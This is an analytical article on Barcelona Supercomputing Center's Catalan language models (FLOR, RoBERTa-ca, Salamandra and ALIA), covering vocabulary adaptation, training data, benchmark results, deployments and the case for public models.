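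Adaptation generally made the models worse at English. Cerebras-GPT fell from 36.0 to 28.3 on English questions after vocabulary adaptation, and FLOR-760M scored below BLOOM-1.1B on every English test except PAWS-X, where it led by 0.1 points. Cerebras-GPT lost less of its English with the new tokenizer than with its old one, which was designed for English. Da Dalt and colleagues could not explain this. Perhaps the old tokenizer cuts Catalan and Spanish words into fragments that English also uses, so training on those languages disturbs embeddings that English depends on.

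### How strong is the case for adaptation?

The comparison with training from scratch is convincing for a public body with a limited budget. BSC was choosing how to use its own computing time, and somebody else had already paid to train Cerebras-GPT on 26 billion English tokens. Because of that earlier training, the comparison doesn't show that adaptation makes better use of the same total amount of training.

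Da Dalt and colleagues also conclude that a multilingual model is a better starting point than an English one. That is plausible, but their experiment is weak evidence for it. BLOOM had trained on 341 billion tokens, 13 times as many as Cerebras-GPT, including about 3.75 billion in Catalan and 37 billion in Spanish. Before BSC adapted it, BLOOM-1.1B scored 44.7 on CatalanQA, higher than Cerebras-GPT scored after adaptation. An English model trained on as many tokens might have closed some of the gap. The team acknowledges that BLOOM's larger training set probably explains much of its advantage.

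The results may also make BSC's improvement to BLOOM look larger than it was, because they leave out BLOOM-1.7B, the source of FLOR-1.3B. The nearest comparison is with the smaller BLOOM-1.1B, so some of the rise from 44.7 to 54.3 on CatalanQA may come from starting with a bigger model. The table does include the source of FLOR-760M. That model's improvement of 6.4 points is smaller but more reliable, and it is impressive for a model with 29% fewer weights than its source.

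The new tokenizer may not have contributed to that improvement. BSC never trained BLOOM on the same text with its original tokenizer, so the gain could come entirely from the extra Catalan and Spanish. The Cerebras-GPT comparison doesn't show whether the new tokenizer helped BLOOM, because changing the tokenizer cut the number of Catalan tokens by 30% for Cerebras-GPT but increased it for BLOOM. Even a new tokenizer as large as BLOOM's would have needed 1.39 tokens per Catalan word, barely below the original's 1.42. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) argues that whether a tokenizer needs changing depends on how well it already suits the language, and BLOOM's suited Catalan well. The experiment therefore supports replacing an English tokenizer, but the only benefit it proved for BLOOM is a smaller model.

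### FLOR-6.3B

BSC then adapted BLOOM-7.1B in the same way, using 140 billion tokens split equally between Catalan, Spanish and English. Most of the Catalan came from CATalog documents with a quality score of at least 0.6. According to the word counts in Projecte Aina's *FLOR-6.3B*, the Catalan part had about 16 billion words before repetition. At 1.53 tokens per word, that is nearly 25 billion distinct tokens, five times as many as in the earlier mix.

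Cerebras supplied the computing power and announced the model in January 2024. Training took two and a half days on 16 of its CS-2 systems, each built around a single very large chip. The company said the smaller vocabulary cut the cost of running the model by more than 10%. For Catalan text, most of that saving is lost because the new tokenizer produces about 8% more tokens than BLOOM's.

This time BSC did publish scores for the source model. FLOR-6.3B did better than BLOOM-7.1B on 21 of 26 comparisons, tied on one and did worse on four. The largest gains were on CoQCat, from 58.5 to 66.0, and the Catalan version of COPA, from 72.6 to 78.0. Translation from English into Catalan rose from 34.3 to 39.3 BLEU. The CatalanQA score rose by only 2.3 points, and the score for translated questions in Catalan fell by 1.9.

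English performance mostly held up or improved, probably in part because English's share of the training text had doubled and now included web pages and books. But the model was also much larger and had more training, so the change in the mix can't explain the whole result. Cerebras's chief executive described FLOR-6.3B as significantly better than competing Spanish models. The published comparison with BLOOM can't support that claim because it includes none of those competitors.

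A model that only continues text is awkward to use, so BSC made FLOR-6.3B Instructed. Its training examples came from InstruCAT, from part of the English dataset Dolly, and from Spanish and Catalan instructions that BSC commissioned. The model card, Projecte Aina's *FLOR-6.3B Instructed*, includes an example prompt with a short passage about the city of Mataró and a question about how many people live there. The model answers "130 000", a figure from the passage.

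The model card has no test scores, but BSC later tested the model for the *Salamandra Technical Report*, using another AI model to grade answers from 1 to 5. In Spanish, FLOR averaged 1.59 for commonsense reasoning, compared with 3.66 for Meta's similar-sized Llama 3.1. The gap was smaller for reading comprehension, where FLOR averaged 2.98 and Llama 3.53. That pattern fits a model whose instructions were largely about extracting and labelling information, although Spanish was not the main language of those instructions.

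BSC no longer supports the instructed model either. Others could still build on FLOR-6.3B because its Apache 2.0 licence permits commercial use and modification. *Aitana 6.3B*, for example, is a version trained further on Valencian administrative and political text.

### RoBERTa-ca

BSC also used vocabulary adaptation for encoders. RoBERTa-ca, from 2025, is based on mRoBERTa, a BSC encoder for 35 European languages. BSC gave it a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens and trained it further on 95 GB of Catalan text. The *RoBERTa-ca Model Card* attributes the funding to ILENIA, a Spanish government project, and does not mention Aina.

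Changing the vocabulary cut the model from 283 million weights to 125 million. RoBERTa's standard design uses 768 weights per token embedding, so removing about 206,000 tokens accounts for the whole reduction. The model shrank by a much larger proportion than FLOR did, because embeddings take up more than half of a small multilingual encoder.

RoBERTa-ca is easy to confuse with two older models that BSC trained from scratch. BSC-LT's *roberta-base-ca* is BERTa under another name. BSC trained the successor, roberta-base-ca-v2, on about 35 GB of text, according to PromptLayer's *roberta-base-ca-v2*.

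BSC tested RoBERTa-ca on CLUB. The next table also includes MrBERT-ca, a newer encoder that Tamayo, Lacunza and colleagues made by vocabulary adaptation (*MrBERT*, 2026). The averages cover all seven CLUB scores, including part-of-speech tagging, on which every model scored about 99.

| Model | Weights (millions) | Names | Sentence similarity | News subjects | Entailment | ViquiQuAD | XQuAD-ca | Average |
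|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTa | 126 | 89.5 | 81.4 | 73.2 | 80.1 | 86.7 | 67.4 | 82.4 |
| mRoBERTa | 283 | 88.3 | 79.5 | 72.4 | 82.4 | 87.9 | 69.4 | 82.7 |
| RoBERTa-ca | 125 | 89.7 | 83.0 | 72.8 | 82.1 | 87.3 | 70.5 | 83.5 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | 561 | 89.5 | 83.5 | 74.1 | 86.6 | 90.4 | 76.1 | 85.6 |
| MrBERT-ca | 150 | 88.0 | 85.4 | 75.0 | 86.9 | 89.6 | 74.5 | 85.5 |

RoBERTa-ca scores about a point higher than BERTa on average, and slightly higher than mRoBERTa, which has more than twice as many weights. Facebook's XLM-RoBERTa-large, from 2019, still beats it on everything except names. A company might reasonably choose RoBERTa-ca anyway if cost and speed matter to it as well as accuracy.

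Tamayo and colleagues report state-of-the-art results for MrBERT-ca on CLUB, but they compared it only with the smaller XLM-RoBERTa. The large version scores the same as MrBERT-ca on average, so MrBERT-ca's advantage is that it has only about a quarter of the weights. BSC made it by adapting its multilingual model first to Spanish and then to Catalan. This worked better than going straight to Catalan, even though the Spanish and Catalan vocabularies shared only 32% of their tokens.

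Tamayo and colleagues also found a possible disadvantage of changing the vocabulary. They trained versions of their models that can run with a quarter of their attention heads, the parts that relate words in a text to one another. MrBERT-ca lost 3.06 points when reduced in this way, while the legal and biomedical models, which had kept their original vocabulary, lost much less. The team suspects that a reduced model has too little capacity to learn the new embeddings well, especially when there is less text to learn from.

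## How well do Aina's models and their successors serve Catalan speakers now?

BSC built FLOR and Ǎguila from models that others had trained. After installing MareNostrum 5, a supercomputer with 4,480 Nvidia H100 processors, it used the machine to train Salamandra from scratch. Salamandra is a family of generative models for 35 European languages, with versions of 2, 7 and 40 billion weights. The largest is now called ALIA-40b, after the Spanish government's AI programme.

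The *Salamandra Technical Report* gives two reasons for training from scratch. The companies behind open models such as Llama and Qwen do not fully disclose their training text, and most of these models are trained mainly on English. Starting from scratch let BSC choose and document all the text, but it required far more computing power. The 7B model processed 12.9 trillion tokens, about 90 times as many as BSC had used to adapt FLOR-6.3B. This took 49 days on up to 512 processors, and BSC expected the 40B model to take about 215 days.

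The first ALIA models came out in January 2025, according to *First AI language models available in the four official languages* (datos.gob.es, 2025). Spain and the EU provided about €10 million for the development phase, according to *Case Study on ALIA* (2026) by OSOR, the European Commission's open source observatory. Aina mainly contributed data, including CATalog for the training text and CoQCat and other datasets for the instruction data.

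### How much Catalan did the models see?

Salamandra's training collection contains 2.25 trillion words. English accounts for 41.7%, Spanish for 16.6% and Catalan for 1.7%, or 39.1 billion words. BSC reached that Catalan figure by including every Catalan document twice. It also doubled the Spanish, Basque and Galician text and cut back on programming code, to give the languages of Spain enough weight in the mixture. Without the doubling, Catalan's share would have been just under 1%.

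Repetition gives a model more training on the same text but adds no new words or facts. Because the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) also doubled the Spanish text, the model still trained on more than nine Spanish words for every Catalan one. ALIA-40b trained on a similar mixture about 3.6 times over, judging by the figures in BSC's *ALIA-40b Model Card*.

BSC built the tokenizer's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens from the same amount of text in each language, about 93 million words. As a result, Catalan needs nearly as few tokens per word as it would with a Catalan-only tokenizer with a 50,000-token vocabulary.

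### The 2026 instructed versions

The first instructed Salamandra models learned from 272,869 examples, 13% in Catalan and 67% in English. BSC had not yet trained them on preferences, a step in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers to the same request.

The Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) included that step in its June 2026 version, *ALIA-40b-instruct-2606*. The model first trained on 713,619 conversations and then on pairs of answers to about 70,000 requests, 18% of them in Catalan. It can read 163,840 tokens at once, compared with 4,096 in ALIA's original training. BSC reports that it follows instructions more reliably, handles long conversations better and is harder to trick into harmful answers.

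The number of Catalan training conversations rose from 35,444 to 87,011, but people wrote or translated only about 5,000 of them in full. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, translated, wrote or altered about three-quarters of the total, including translated maths problems that make up 40%. This is a cheap way to get training data, but ALIA learns much of its conversational Catalan from another model and may copy that model's mistakes.

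A July 2026 version can use other software, but its later training included even less Catalan. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center did that training mainly in English because there were too few good datasets in other languages.

### Test results in Catalan

BSC and its partners built IberoBench (2025), a benchmark that tests generative models in Spanish, Catalan, Basque, Galician and Portuguese. It has 62 tasks, including 21 for Catalan. People wrote the questions in the language being tested, translated them or thoroughly checked a machine translation. The table gives some of the Catalan results from the *Salamandra Technical Report*. None of the models in the table had instruction tuning, and the 40B model had not finished training. Gemma is Google's family of open models.

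| Test in Catalan (% correct) | Salamandra 7B | FLOR-6.3B | Gemma-2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Salamandra 40B, unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a story's ending (chance: 50) | 75.5 | 70.9 | 75.5 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Causes, COPA (chance: 50) | 84.0 | 76.8 | 78.8 | 78.8 | 85.2 |
| Entailment, written in Catalan (chance: 33) | 51.9 | 49.8 | 55.3 | 53.3 | 54.3 |
| Paraphrases, PAWS-X (chance: 50) | 67.5 | 60.8 | 72.4 | 68.7 | 67.4 |
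| School maths, MGSM | 8 | 0 | 22 | 10 | 11 |

Salamandra 7B beat FLOR-6.3B on all five tests. It matched or beat Gemma on the two that depend on everyday reasoning and scored lower on the other three. The 40B model was only slightly better than the 7B on most of the tests, despite having five times as many weights.

The extra Catalan text seems to have helped. On COPA, Gemma scored 94.0 in English and 78.8 in Catalan, a drop of 15 points. Salamandra 7B's score fell by only 7 points, from 91.0 to 84.0. BSC also found that the Salamandra models were particularly good at judging whether a Catalan sentence is acceptable.

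Most people use instructed models, though, and the results for those were less favourable. When BSC had another AI model grade the answers, Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B, from a French company, scored highest in most tasks and languages among models of about that size. All the rivals date from 2024 or earlier, so even Salamandra's wins are weak evidence of how it compares with current models.

The published scores for the June 2026 version include no rival models and are not broken down by language, so they don't show how it compares with rivals in Catalan. For instruction following, an AI judge gave it 69 out of 100 and human evaluators gave it 86, but the human evaluation used only 20 examples.

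### Outside tests

*LLM performance on mathematical reasoning in Catalan language*, a study from Valencia, compared ALIA and DeepSeek with leading models on secondary-school problems from the Kangaroo Mathematics Competition, each with five possible answers. ALIA did worst. That is a poor result for a student who wants help with homework in Catalan, but it is mostly evidence about maths. ALIA could have understood every question and still failed to solve the problems, and BSC acknowledges that its models are weak at maths. The researchers describe DeepSeek as a recent arrival, so they probably tested ALIA before BSC added the translated maths problems.

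In July 2026, the volunteer group Softcatalà evaluated how well 19 models handle Catalan. The best was neither GPT nor Claude, as Noguera Martínez reported in *Quina és la millor IA en català* (2026). Softcatalà also recommended a free alternative that people can run privately at home.

Softcatalà has good reason to want a Catalan public model to succeed, but it recommends foreign models for ordinary computers. Its September guide to the open models that work best in Catalan, *Models d'intel·ligència artificial en català per a usar en local*, recommends a compressed version of Qwen3.5 9B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, for a computer with 8 GB of memory. The alternative is Google's Gemma 3 4B. Memory can't be why the guide doesn't recommend Salamandra 7B, which is smaller than the Qwen model and would take up about 4 GB with similar compression.

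In November 2026 Softcatalà launched ArenaCat, a site where Catalan speakers compare models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Softcatalà's own article in VIA Empresa, *Softcatalà llança GarbellaVeus i ArenaCat* (2026), presents it as a way for the community to choose how AI should sound in Catalan. Blind votes can pick up stiff or foreign-sounding language that a multiple-choice test would miss. But they also reflect the tastes of whoever takes part, and voters may prefer a fluent answer to a correct one.

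### Translation

Aina has done better with models built for a single job. In 2023 its Catalan-to-Spanish translator averaged 55.1 on tests that compare machine translations with human ones, ahead of Google's 53.2. Its Spanish-to-Catalan translator averaged 47.6, effectively tied with Google's 47.8. Aina's free public models were then as good as the product most people used, though Google may have improved since.

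The Salamandra results also favour specialised translators, because teaching a model to converse can evidently damage its ability to translate. Before instruction tuning, the 2B and 7B models were among the best of their size at translation. Afterwards their scores fell so much that the *Salamandra Technical Report* calls the decline "particularly worrying". BSC also offers SalamandraTA, a version of Salamandra for translation.

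### Dialects, Spanish influence and gender

Salamandra's training text includes Central, Valencian and Balearic Catalan, but Central Catalan dominates CATalog. Only one of the 21 Catalan tasks in IberoBench is labelled as Valencian, so a model could score well on the benchmark and still answer Valencian and Balearic speakers in Central Catalan.

Aitana 6.3B, the Valencian version of FLOR-6.3B, is a response to this problem. Its extra training should help with the vocabulary of official documents, but probably less with everyday speech. ALIA has since added a bilingual collection from the Valencian government's official gazette, which has the same limitation.

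Aranese, the variety of Occitan native to the Val d'Aran in the Catalan Pyrenees, has much less text available than Catalan. The Institut d'Estudis Aranesos, the language's academy, gave BSC an Occitan collection for ALIA. Salamandra's training text had only 68.6 million words of Occitan, less than 0.2% of the Catalan total, and BSC did not double the Occitan text as it did for the larger languages of Spain. The June 2026 instructions contain no Occitan. ALIA may be a useful starting point for work on Aranese, but it is unlikely to be a good assistant in the language.

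A model could produce Spanish constructions with Catalan words because its training text contains so much Spanish, or because some of its Catalan data was translated from Spanish. For example, MentorCA, which supplied 5,047 of ALIA's Catalan conversations, is a machine translation of a Spanish dataset.

The usual tests are poorly suited to catching this. Most check whether an answer is right, and BSC's first AI judge, Prometheus 2, had been trained to grade answers in English. BSC noticed problems when it applied new grading criteria in other languages. Salamandra's good results at spotting unacceptable sentences are encouraging, but it may still write such sentences itself, just as people often make errors they can recognise.

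Gender bias is easier to see in Catalan than in English, because many adjectives and job titles have masculine and feminine forms and a model often has to choose one. Ferrando (2026) used adjectives to look for it in ChatGPT-4o, Gemini Flash 2.0 and the smallest instruction-tuned Salamandra model. Barcelona Supercomputing Center says a full evaluation of social bias in ALIA is still in progress. Until that is finished, there is little reason to assume that a public model is fairer than a commercial one.

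### Downloads, deployments and speakers

The June 2026 version of ALIA had 1,059 downloads in a month on Hugging Face, the site where BSC publishes its models. That figure is a poor measure of how many people use it, because a town hall could download the model once and serve thousands of residents, and a researcher may download it several times without building anything. The 40B model also needs several expensive processors, so most individuals would reach it only through someone else's service.

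OSOR describes several projects in the public sector, based partly on an interview with the Spanish ministry that runs ALIA:

- A government laboratory, GobTechLab, is identifying and testing about 19 possible uses.
- Municipal assistants help residents with procedures and put bureaucratic language into plainer words.
- The tax authorities are exploring tools for internal work and for helping taxpayers.
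- Cardiomentor adapts ALIA to help primary care doctors detect heart failure early.

Most of these are trials or plans, and the municipal assistants are the closest to something the public would use. OSOR gives no figures for how many people use the municipal assistants, or how often they use them in Catalan. A Spanish tax assistant could be a success for ALIA without making any difference to Catalan. BSC offers the June 2026 model for research and development and does not guarantee that it is fit for commercial use.

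Progress toward Aina's original purpose should be measured by how many people get a service in Catalan that they would otherwise have used in Spanish or English. Download counts and lists of pilot projects can't show this.

### Are public models still needed?

The main objection to further spending is that commercial chatbots now write Catalan well without using Aina's models. The technologist Albert Cuesta told Ara, in *The AI will undergo a selection process* (2026), that all twelve commercial chatbots understand written Catalan and three can converse in it. He presumably meant conversing aloud, since many more than three can reply in writing. OSOR acknowledges that ALIA does not match the largest commercial models in general ability. If a free commercial service gives better answers in good Catalan, most speakers have no practical reason to look for a public one.

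Some campaigners dispute how good the commercial models are. *El català en temps d'IA* (2026), from Municipis per la Independència, an association of pro-independence councils, reports that large AI systems perform 27% worse on average in Catalan than in English and are weakest at translating into Catalan. An average like this depends heavily on the choice of models and tests. Even if the figure is accurate, a commercial model could be much worse in Catalan than in English and still beat ALIA in both.

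Genís Roca, president of Accent Obert, accepts that chatbots answer in Catalan, but told Ara that AI "thinks in Wisconsin and translates into Catalan". The worry is that a grammatically correct answer may still assume American customs, institutions or history. Fundació Irla (2026), a Catalan political foundation, likewise lists cultural homogenisation among the risks of AI for smaller languages. Accent Obert planned to give the leading chatbots official Catalan exams, including university entrance papers, which would test part of Roca's claim. The exams would also be useful for testing ALIA, since DeepSeek generated many of its Catalan conversations.

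Supporters of Aina also argue that its open data helped the commercial models learn Catalan. That would fulfil the project's aim of getting other developers to include Catalan. Roca credits Aina with increasing the Catalan text available for training AI a hundredfold. The published figures show a much smaller increase, since CATalog has only about ten times as many words as CaText.

Companies plausibly used some of this text, but there is no direct evidence of how much it helped. Most of CATalog comes from web pages that a large company could collect for itself, and the licence on the whole collection forbids commercial use. Aina is more likely to have made a difference through its more distinctive contributions, such as forum posts, human translations and tests. To measure the effect, a company would have to train the same model with and without Aina's data and publish the results.

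Control is a stronger argument for having alternatives. Ara's *Digits and junk*, a review of chatbots' language support, found that several companies had published no full list of supported languages, which left the quality and future of their Catalan uncertain. A company can also change its prices or withdraw a model. An organisation that runs a model on its own computers can keep using the version it has tested, and does not have to send patients' or residents' data to anyone else.

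However, any model that people can download offers the same privacy and control, including Qwen and Gemma. If one of those writes better Catalan, a hospital can use it instead of a model from Barcelona. A public model is therefore justified only if it offers something that the foreign open models lack.

The main advantage of BSC's models may be that their training data is documented. BSC lists the sources of ALIA's original training text and has published the datasets it used for later training, so researchers can check how much Valencian the data contains or where a bias might have come from. But anyone who wants the summary of the sources' licences has to request it by email, and nobody outside DeepSeek can fully trace what shaped the training conversations its model wrote. BSC can also decide how much Catalan goes into its next model, whereas Alibaba and Google have no obligation to include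 any.
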